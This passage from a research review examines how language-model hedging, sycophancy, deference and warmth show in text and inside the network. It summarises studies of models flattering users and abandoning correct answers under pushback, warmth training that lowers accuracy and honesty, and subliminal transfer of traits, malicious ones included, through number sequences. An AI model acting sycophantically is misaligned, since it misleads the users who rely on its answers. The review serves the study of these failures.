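CURE can use the confidence scores to drop claims below a chosen threshold, then write the final answer from the rest and show their scores. This avoids doubtful statements, but omitting claims is also a form of hedging, and readers can't see which ones the model left out.

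### Penalizing a list of hedges

Some developers want fewer hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write detailed image captions, where it could avoid errors by being vague. The method multiplies the reward R for a caption by a penalty based on the number of phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B":

R_new = R × exp(−c × max(0, n − n_free))

Here n is the number of such phrases, n_free is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If c is 0.1, each phrase beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, and five extra phrases reduce it by about 39%.

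The allowance applies to the whole caption, unlike a label on a single token, so it permits occasional hedges but discourages hedging everything.

However, the penalty counts hedges whether or not the doubt is justified. Suppose two captions of the same length describe a street, one from a sharp photograph and one from a blurred one. If both exceed the allowance by three hedges, both lose the same share of their reward, even though the blurred photograph may justify every hedge. The penalty also misses doubt the model expresses without a listed phrase.

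ClaimDiff-RL handles this distinction separately, using a second model that is given the image and compares the caption with a reference caption. This model treats a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim, so judging a hedge requires the image as well as the caption's words.

A model can also avoid both errors and hedges by saying less, which a count of hedging phrases would not detect. In the same study, training on a single score for the whole caption reduced false claims but made captions shorter, with more facts missing.

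### The standard for a correct hedge

These methods all change a phrase or number attached to a claim, but they use different standards to decide what it should be. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning uses the model's own consistency, CURE uses outside evidence, and UNCLE uses whether the model can produce the right answer at all. These standards can lead to contradictory corrections, for example when one model always gives the false answer that goldfish remember things for three seconds, or when another correctly answers "months" 20% of the time and otherwise gives various wrong answers.

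| Standard | "Three seconds", given every time | "Months", given 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Call it "certain" | Call it "almost impossible" |
| CURE | Give it a confidence near 0 | Give it a confidence above 0.8 |
| UNCLE | Express uncertainty | State it plainly, if one of five attempts was right |

An annotator could mark the same place in the answer under all three standards, yet each standard could require something completely different there. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent a model from being confidently wrong. They aim to tell users how confident the model is, which is useful but different from how likely the claim is to be true.

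The effect of a hedge also depends on the reader's experience with the model. Zhou and colleagues had people play a 50-round quiz in which they earned points for relying on a chatbot's correct answers and lost points for relying on its wrong ones. When every correct answer was phrased confidently and every wrong one was hedged, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the rounds where the phrases were reliable, this group made the right choice only 86% of the time. They also relied on hedged answers more often than people in the earlier test (9% compared with 3%), even though every hedged answer in their game was wrong.

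## Where do sycophancy and deference show, in the text and inside the model?

Sycophancy is harder to mark in text than hedging. An annotator can highlight flattery, but an answer can also be sycophantic by stating a falsehood in ordinary words or leaving a user's mistake uncorrected. Inside a model, sycophancy seems more localized. Researchers have reduced it by altering a small part of the network and increased it by pushing the activations along a single direction. These small changes affect whole answers, however, so a localized cause doesn't imply that only a few words change.

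### What a reader could mark

Praise is the easiest form of sycophancy to mark in a text. But *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that praise and agreement can occur separately, so marking praise doesn't find the other forms.

A reader can mark where an answer agrees with a false claim if the answer repeats the claim and the reader knows it is false. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang and colleagues took 3,480 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and had a language model copy out the continuous stretch of each answer that conveyed its stance on the user's claim. The model produced a usable stretch for 95.9% of the answers.

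The model had to choose a single stretch, so its high success rate doesn't mean that the rest of each answer was neutral. The stretch can also mix different forms of sycophancy. In one worked example from the model's instructions, the answer contains "You make an incredibly brilliant point!" followed by agreement that the sun revolves around the earth. The example marks both sentences as the stance, without separating the praise from the false claim.

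Social forms of sycophancy, which protect a user's self-image, are harder still. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that covers four of these forms.

| Form | What counts as sycophantic | What a reader could mark |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The answer reassures the user emotionally | The reassuring phrases |
| Indirectness | The answer avoids direct guidance | Tentative phrases, but not the missing advice |
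| Framing | The answer accepts the user's premise | Often nothing |
| Moral | The model clears both sides of the same quarrel | Nothing in either answer alone |

Suppose someone asks how to get their sister to apologize for refusing to lend them money. An answer with sensible tips on raising the subject is sycophantic because it accepts without question that the sister owes an apology, even though each tip may be fine.

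Moral sycophancy shows only when two answers are compared. The benchmark takes 1,591 forum posts about quarrels in which other users judged the poster to be in the right, and retells each from the other person's side. A model might reasonably find either person not at fault, but finding both not at fault is inconsistent.

For the first three forms, a language model scores each answer as a whole, so the scores don't show where in the answer the sycophancy is. They may also count politeness as sycophancy, as Isley and colleagues found.

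### Sentences that change the outcome

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences that lead a model to agree with a user, testing four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each multiple-choice science question came at the end of a conversation in which a user shared a personal story or doubts and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without this pressure.

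To measure the effect of a sentence sₖ, Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from the text just before the sentence and 20 times from the text just after it:

importance(sₖ) = share correct without sₖ − share correct with sₖ

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. For example, the model might reach the right answer in 16 of 20 attempts without the sentence and in only 6 of 20 with it.

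In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. At first, the model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion, tidal waves and sedimentation. The log ratio of the two answers' probabilities fell from 5.4 to −2.4, which means the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

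A reader could easily mark that sentence, but many anchors are less obvious. A language model classified 41% of the anchors from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as plausible but incorrect reasoning, which a reader could recognize only by knowing the science. The word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in sentences that led the model to the right answer. But a rule based on that word was right only 50–56% of the time across the four models, compared with 50% for guessing.

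An anchor steers the answer towards sycophancy but need not state the sycophantic answer itself. Deleting the anchor from the finished text would leave the wrong conclusion in place. Its effect may also be less permanent than the name suggests. Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 conversations with the Llama model, and 101 of those conversations ended in a sycophantic answer. If most of the anchors were in those 101 conversations, each contained a dozen or so on average. Each anchor lowers the share of correct completions by at least 0.5, and that share can't fall below 0, so a dozen anchors can occur in one text only if the model's chance of being right repeatedly recovered between them.

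Duszenko also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect sycophantic anchors. One set of probes used the activations at the end of the user's prompt, before any reasoning, and another used those at the end of the anchor. Duszenko also compared probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies. In that comparison, any sentence with an importance of at least 0.2 counted as an anchor.

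| Model | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at anchor | Probe in comparison with text | Word-frequency classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 55.1% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 66.7% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 63.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68.3% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |

Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The rise in probe accuracy supports the first claim. But for three of the models, the probe at the end of the prompt was right 63–68% of the time, clearly better than guessing, so the activations already contained some information about what would follow.

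The comparison with text gave different results for different models. For Llama, the probe beat the word-frequency classifier by 15.2 percentage points, and Duszenko concludes that Llama's sycophancy is partly an internal state that the text doesn't reveal. Counting words is a crude method, though, and a person who followed the argument might notice faults that the classifier missed, so the true gap between the activations and the text could be smaller.

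For Falcon, the text classifier beat the probes by 8.7 points. Falcon combines ordinary transformer layers with components that keep a running summary of the text, and the probes had access only to the transformer layers. Duszenko suggests the other components hold the missing information, but did not test this. A simpler possibility is that Falcon's sycophancy shows mainly in its wording.

### Training on the words that differ

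If sycophancy is confined to a few words, training that concentrates on those words should remove it with fewer side effects. *TD-DPO* tests this idea on Chinese conversations between a therapist and an autistic child. If the child says that apples are blue, the therapist should repeat or simplify the question rather than confirm the answer or praise the child. If the child answers "I want candy", a reply that starts chatting about candy also counts as sycophantic because it abandons the question, even though no individual word in it is wrong.

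The researchers built their training pairs in three steps:

1. A language model took real conversations and replaced the child's last answer with a mistaken or evasive one.
2. A model trained on therapy conversations wrote the therapist's reply.
3. If the reply was sycophantic, another model edited it as little as possible to make it acceptable. If it was already acceptable, the model made it sycophantic.

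After an expert had removed unsuitable pairs, 912 remained for training and 182 for testing. The method is DPO with one change. In the rejected reply, the log probability becomes a weighted sum:

Σₜ wₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

In the other reply, the weight wₜ is 2 for tokens that differ from the preferred reply and 0.5 for tokens the two replies share. Tokens in the preferred reply keep a weight of 1.

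The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4.1 judged non-sycophantic. It includes ConfPO, the method that trains only on tokens with below-average probability.

| Training | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Yi 1.5 (9 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on therapy conversations | 61.0% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| SFT, then ConfPO | 73.1% | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| SFT, then ordinary DPO | 78.6% | 79.7% | 86.8% |
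| SFT, then TD-DPO | 88.5% | 89.0% | 92.3% |

The token-weighted method therefore beat training on whole replies. It improved on ordinary DPO by 10 of the 182 test replies for Qwen, and by 17 or 18 for the other two models. A human expert judging the Qwen model found a similar gap, 92.9% compared with 87.9%.

Another result complicates the case for localization. When the researchers trained the Qwen model only on the words that differed, 87.9% of its replies were non-sycophantic, just two replies more than with ordinary DPO. The full method's advantage therefore depended on how it treated the shared words, which its weights reinforce. This may help the model keep its usual manner. After TD-DPO, the Qwen model's replies averaged 7.8 tokens with very little repetition, whereas after ordinary DPO they averaged 17.8 tokens and sometimes repeated themselves.

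ConfPO's weaker results suggest that a token's probability is a poor guide to whether it is sycophantic. The tokens that ConfPO would select had an overlap score of 0.63 with the edited tokens, only slightly higher than the 0.59 for a random selection of the same size.

The edited words also made up a sizable part of each reply. GPT-4o marked the smallest sycophantic stretches it could find in 503 sycophantic replies, and these covered 43% of the characters on average. The replies in the training and test pairs are only about 13 to 17 characters long, so even a short phrase takes up much of the text. A method that works on them might work less well on a long answer that gradually develops a user's mistake.

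### Attention heads and neurons

Several studies have looked for sycophancy inside the network. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads pass information between positions in the text, and then an MLP block processes each position separately. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared these parts in two small models. The researchers asked each model questions from TruthfulQA, then objected to its answers without giving a reason. Gemma 3 replaced 40.7% of its correct answers with incorrect ones, and Llama 3.2 replaced 51.7%.

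The researchers trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. Each probe defines a direction w, and they shifted the activations h along it while the model was writing:

h_steered = h + α · σ · w / ‖w‖

Here σ scales the shift and α sets its strength and sign, with negative values pushing away from sycophancy. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers lowered the rate at which correct answers became incorrect to 34.4% for Gemma and 25.0% for Llama, compared with 45.1% and 42.7% for random directions in the heads. Steering the MLP blocks gave 43.9% and 44.4%, about the same as random directions, even though probes on Gemma's MLP blocks had reached 97.3% accuracy. Steering therefore does not always work well where probes detect sycophancy accurately.

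While the models wrote their second answers, the heads most associated with sycophancy attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. But a model can apologize without changing its answer. In one example, a model had correctly answered that Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. After the user objected, the unsteered model apologized and switched to the wrong answer. The steered model also apologized and told the user that they were right to question it, but it repeated the correct answer. An annotator looking for deferential phrases would mark both replies, even though only the unsteered model changed its answer.

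The heads also don't simply encode truthfulness. Genadi and colleagues tried a direction from earlier work on making models more truthful. It made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly affected how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, changed parameters instead of steering activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then used a probe on these features to find the MLP neurons most associated with sycophancy, and trained only those neurons, about 3% of the total, on non-sycophantic answers. The table shows how often two Gemma 2 models chose the option that matched the user's opinion, where 50% means no preference for that option.

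| Subject of the opinion | 2 billion parameters, before | After | 9 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on language processing | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

Agreement fell sharply on two subjects but rose on politics in both models. Both also accepted delusional statements slightly more often. These neurons clearly influence agreement, but they do not control sycophancy in general.

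Wang and colleagues used their marked stance passages to study what training does to such internal structures. In each of 23 models, they found between 42 and 101 MLP units whose activations distinguished sycophantic passages from others. They summarized the activity of these units as a subspace, a small set of directions, and compared it before and after training:

S = average of cos² θᵢ

The θᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces, so S is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. When the researchers trained a Llama base model to be more sycophantic, S was 0.77 after SFT and 0.94 after DPO. When they trained it to be less sycophantic, the values were 0.80 and 0.94. They take this as evidence that SFT rewrites such patterns while reward-based training mostly reuses them.

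The comparison was uneven, however. SFT ran for 120 steps in one direction and 360 in the other, while DPO ran for 60. On one of the study's behavioural scores, the two SFT models scored 0.89 and 0.44, while the two DPO models scored 0.37 and 0.34. The geometry may have moved so little under DPO partly because the models' behaviour also changed little.

### One direction, many words

Yang and colleagues show how a compact change inside a model can alter a whole answer. They took 450 prompts in which a user describes themselves, states an opinion and asks a question with two options, A and B. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations after the letter that agreed with the user and after the letter that didn't, keeping the rest of the text the same. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a direction, v.

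They then had the models answer 20 open questions based on plausible but mistaken beliefs, and added the direction at every token:

a ← a + α · σ · v / ‖v‖

A language model rated the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. With a push of strength α = 3, scaled by σ as before, the average rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3. The answers stayed about as coherent as they were without the push. So in two of the three models, a direction found from a single letter made free-form answers of up to 200 tokens more sycophantic.

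The same added direction could affect both conspicuous and ordinary words. As a simplified example, suppose it raises the raw score of "Absolutely" by 2 and lowers the score of "but" by 0.1. If "Absolutely" had a probability of 0.10 at the start of the answer, it now has about 0.45. Wherever "but" had a probability of 0.20, it now has about 0.18, so across 100 such positions the model would write it about 18 times instead of 20. A reader could mark "Absolutely" but would not notice two missing uses of "but".

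Yang and colleagues didn't measure which words changed. Their direction may also measure a warm or personal manner as well as agreement. When they used it to score training data, the datasets with the highest scores contained many positive words, such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", as well as named people.

### The stage of training at which sycophancy appears

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to RLHF and DPO, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user argues against it. Perez and colleagues' opinion test measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated views. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

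| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
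| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that followed preference training.

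Two of the behaviors ELEPHANT measures, validation and indirectness, rose sharply during SFT in every model family. These behaviors often show in particular phrases. Framing, in which the model accepts the user's premises, often doesn't show in any particular phrase and was already common in the base models. A comparison of base and aligned models could therefore find the reassuring phrases but miss the accepted premises, because both models accept them.

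Human preferences may still contribute to sycophancy. Developers often use stronger models to write SFT examples, and those models have usually had preference training, so the preferences they learned can enter through the examples. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets.

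Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they only counted changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how hard the user's claim pushes the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. They measured these separately in 13 models at various stages of training, using multiple-choice questions. For the model's own answer a and a suggested answer x,

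gap = log P(a) − log P(x)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push toward it is at least as large as the original gap in log probability between the two answers. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested one 0.10, a gap of about 2.1. An aligned model gives them 0.98 and 0.01, a gap of about 4.6. A push of 3 changes the base model's answer but not the aligned model's, although both were influenced equally.

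The study found that every base model already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", but that the tendency to give up an answer in conversation developed later, with further training. When the user only wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named another answer, most of the aligned models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones, so they were apparently complying with the user instead of weighing evidence.

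This seems to conflict with the high SycEval scores of the base models in the table. The kind of objection may explain the difference. In SycEval, another model writes increasingly elaborate rebuttals, which appeal to authority, offer justifications and finally cite sources. Such a rebuttal may affect a base model much as a claim placed before a question does. Base models also wrote more malformed answers in that test, which makes their scores less reliable.

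### Signs of deference

Yao and colleagues also measured deference in the substance of answers by varying who endorsed an answer in the prompt. The endorser was a professor who specialized in the subject, a stranger, or someone who admitted to getting such things wrong almost every time. Every base model gave more weight to the professor than to an unreliable source, and ranked the sources in the same order as the aligned models derived from it. Deference to expertise is therefore present before alignment, though further training changed its strength.

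Deference can also be reasonable, since a professor's view is usually better evidence than a stranger's. In this test, the whole answer was one letter, so the wording showed no trace of deference. Only a comparison with the answer to the same question without the endorsement could reveal the influence.

People's wording does contain signs of status, and some are in words that hardly anyone notices. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Echoes of Power*, studied discussions among Wikipedia editors and arguments before the US Supreme Court. They counted categories of function words, such as articles, prepositions and quantifiers, and measured how far one person's use of a category follows another's:

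C = P(reply contains the category, given that the remark contains it) − P(reply contains the category)

If someone uses a quantifier such as "some" or "many" in 30% of all their replies to a person, but in 36% of their replies to that person's remarks that contain one, C is 0.06. People with less power echoed more. Wikipedia editors echoed administrators more than they echoed other editors, and lawyers echoed the justices more than the justices echoed them.

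This kind of deference is spread through a conversation. No single "some" is deferential, and a reader could not detect the deference even from a complete list of the quantifiers in a reply without also seeing the earlier remarks. An annotator would have nothing to highlight, and a model would learn nothing useful about deference from two replies that differed in one quantifier.

The subtraction in the formula is especially important for language models, because aligned models use some constructions much more than people do. Suppose a model uses at least one noun made from a verb, such as "exploration", in 95% of its replies, whatever the user writes. It will match nearly every user who writes such nouns, but C will be zero because the model isn't responding to the user's style. A positive C would show only that the model echoes people. To link the echoing to deference, a researcher would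 also have to vary the user's apparent status, as Yao and colleagues did with their professor and stranger, and check whether the model echoes the professor more.

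## Can tone be changed without changing what the model says?

It is fairly easy to change a single answer's tone without changing its verdict, as Isley and colleagues did with forum comments. Training a model to adopt a new tone is riskier because what it learns from the rewritten answers also affects its answers to other questions. In the main experiment on this, models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' mistakes. A later study attributes much of this effect to the training conversations rather than the warmth.

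### Training models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) selected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with 3,667 replies, balanced across six types of request, such as factual questions, advice and refusals. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound warmer while preserving its meaning and facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five aligned models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

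*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting instructions. These call for empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, contractions and an inclusive "we". They forbid emojis and most greetings, so the warmth had to come largely from the body of the reply. A reader could pick out a sentence of reassurance but would hardly notice an extra "we" or "don't".

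To score warmth, the researchers used GPT-2 to compare how probable a text is after a phrase that suggests closeness and after one that suggests distance. With one phrase of each kind, the score for a text y would be

W(y) = log P(y | "My friend said") − log P(y | "The stranger said")

The full measure also uses words such as "mentor" and "dictator". Because this log ratio is a sum over tokens, a text can score highly for one affectionate phrase or for hundreds of words that each suit a friend slightly better. The researchers reported only total scores, so we can't tell which happened. The scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off. The researchers tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found these models warmer than the originals.

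The table shows how much the error rate rose on four sets of questions, averaged over the five models. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The gap between warm and original models averaged 6.8 points, or 7.43 in a regression that controls for model and task. It grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for or deference to the model.

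The abstract gives a much larger range of 10 to 30 points, but none of the four averages reaches 10. The larger figures presumably come from particular models in particular conditions. For example, merely instructing a Qwen model to be warm raised its errors by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, and training usually had a stronger effect than instructions. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which describes the extreme, while the 7.43 points are a better guide to the typical effect.

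### What the controls rule out

Warmth training did not make the models generally less capable. They scored about as well as before on MMLU and GSM8K and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

Answer length explains little of the rise in errors. Warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The 143-character difference would therefore account for about half a point. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found a rise of 6.99 points.

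As the most important control, the researchers trained the three largest models on a "cold" version of the same conversations, with concise, direct and unemotional replies. Compared with the original models, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. But learning to be direct may itself protect accuracy, so the cold replies were not a neutral baseline, as the unaltered replies would have been.

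An instruction to change a model's tone can also change its accuracy. Telling three of the models to be warm in a system prompt caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) reports the reverse problem in eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A system prompt that put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic, but also more likely to withhold support that the user deserved. On a smaller set of conversations, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four models more likely to withhold deserved support.

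### A replication that blames the data

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing baseline. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on three of the subjects from the first study.

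| Model | Test | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | −2 | −6 |
| Llama | MedQA | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen | TruthfulQA | −9 | −6 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | −5 | −9 |
| Qwen | MedQA | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek | TruthfulQA | −3 | −2 |
| DeepSeek | TriviaQA | −14 | −5 |
| DeepSeek | MedQA | −10 | −9 |

The average loss is 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the average loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift: long chats differ too much from the short factual questions in the tests.

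This objection is serious, but it may not apply to the larger models in the first study, where cold training on the same conversations did little harm. Shi and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used about ten times as many conversations, and two of their three tests were multiple-choice. Both results could be right if small models lose accuracy from almost any such training and larger ones lose it mainly from warmth. Training the larger models on the unaltered replies would test this.

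The replication also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, the models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time on its sycophancy test, so they had almost no room to get worse.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in a uniformly warm tone and another in a tone suited to each task, such as direct for mathematics and firm where a user was wrong. With uniform warmth, TruthfulQA scores this time were unchanged in two models and 2 points lower in the third. But scores on a counselling test barely rose, and fell for Qwen, so accuracy may have changed little partly because the tone changed less.

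Uniform warmth lowered scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. With the varied tone, they scored 42%, 51% and 62% respectively. This is some evidence that uniform warmth makes models less honest, but GPT-4o wrote the two sets of answers separately, so their content may have differed too.

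Shi and colleagues also question the warmth score. When people had judged which of two answers was more empathetic, the score matched their choice only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. Empathy and warmth differ, and the first study also had human ratings, but the score alone would be weak evidence of a change in tone.

### Which words carried the effect?

The first study is evidence that changing a model's tone can also change what it says. It doesn't show which words in the training replies were responsible.

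Ibrahim and colleagues asked one warm model whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat. It began "I'm so glad you reached out" and went on to say that many of them "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients". Deleting the opening would leave the misleading claim in place. Another warm model, asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, apologized for an earlier mix-up and told the user "You're absolutely right", though there had been no mix-up and the user had only asked a question. It then named John Swinney, but Alex Salmond had resigned and Swinney succeeded him. Perhaps the warm opening led the model into the kind of conversation in which it defers to the user, but we can't tell from this example, since the original model might have made the same mistake.

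The rewriting may also have changed the content slightly. Reassurance is partly content, because telling a worried person that things will be fine makes a claim about the world. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 warm replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or roughly 200 replies, could still be unfaithful (at 95% confidence).

The cold control addresses part of this problem. According to the earlier version of the study, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If so, facts lost in the first rewrite would usually be missing from the cold replies too, yet the cold models stayed accurate. The control doesn't address false reassurance added in the first rewrite, because the second rewrite would have removed it.

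A version of the experiment that masked spans could narrow down the cause. SFT adds up a loss over the tokens of each reply, and a researcher can leave some of them out:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that count in training and 0 for the others. A masked phrase stays in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to write it. Annotators would first mark the warm phrases, and the researcher would then train separate copies of a model.

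| Tokens that count | What a rise in errors would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the marked warm phrases | Learning to write these phrases is enough to reduce accuracy |
| Everything except the marked phrases | The cause lies at least partly elsewhere, such as in pronouns, contractions or altered content |
| Random tokens, as many as in the marked phrases | Training on almost any part of the replies does harm |
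| All tokens of the unaltered replies | Fine-tuning on these conversations does harm without added warmth |

A researcher could compare replies with copies that differ only by one added warm sentence, to separate the effects of pronouns and contractions from those of changed content. They could also make a model trained to sound warm begin its answers neutrally. If its accuracy recovered, the warm opening was steering the rest of the answer; if not, the training had changed more than the opening.

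### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Researchers have already run a masking experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data with no visible sign of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model "You love owls" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then use supervised fine-tuning to train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal, although it never saw the instruction.

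The effect depends heavily on how the student learns. With a teacher that had a preference for cats, the student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training could change them only through a very small add-on (a rank-1 adapter). Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simple changes to the model, which may express the hidden preference more strongly.

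Whether a trait transfers also depends on which model is trained on the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had teacher models with malicious instructions generate number sequences. A Qwen student gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time when trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher, but less than 0.5% of the time when the numbers came from a Llama or Gemma teacher. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical analysis of small networks to explain why a shared starting point matters. The same parameters contribute to both the unrelated outputs and the trait, so a student that copies the outputs tends to move towards the teacher on the trait too.

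To find where in a sequence the signal lies, Liu and colleagues measured how much more probable the teacher's instruction made each response r to a prompt p:

G(p, r) = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

The average is over several neutral instructions. This "preference gap" is a sum over tokens. For each sequence, the researchers calculated what share of the total, ignoring signs, came from the five largest terms. On average, it was about 71% for the malicious trait and 67% for the love of owls.

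Sequences in a related test averaged about 39 tokens, so five tokens would account for 13% of the total if every token contributed equally. The five largest contributions always account for more than an equal share, but their share would still be only about 31% if the contributions followed a normal curve around zero. The gap is therefore clearly concentrated in a few tokens. However, the calculation ignores signs, so some of the five tokens may point away from the trait.

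The measurement alone doesn't show that these tokens cause the transfer. Liu and colleagues cite masking experiments by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the tokens at positions where teachers with different traits would choose differently. Training only on those tokens preserved the transfer, and masking them weakened it.

A reader may not be able to find the signal even when it is concentrated in five tokens, because those tokens differ from one sequence to another. An annotator who knew where they were would still see only numbers, and would need the model's probabilities under both kinds of instruction to recognize the trait.

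### Few positions and few dimensions

Inside the model, the same signal is concentrated in a few dimensions. Liu and colleagues measured how various instructions changed the probabilities of 300 responses. After they subtracted the average for neutral instructions, three dimensions captured between 72.5% and 90.3% of the remaining variation, depending on the model and trait. These figures are less striking given that each test used only 10 or 14 instructions, which limits the variation to at most 9 or 13 dimensions.

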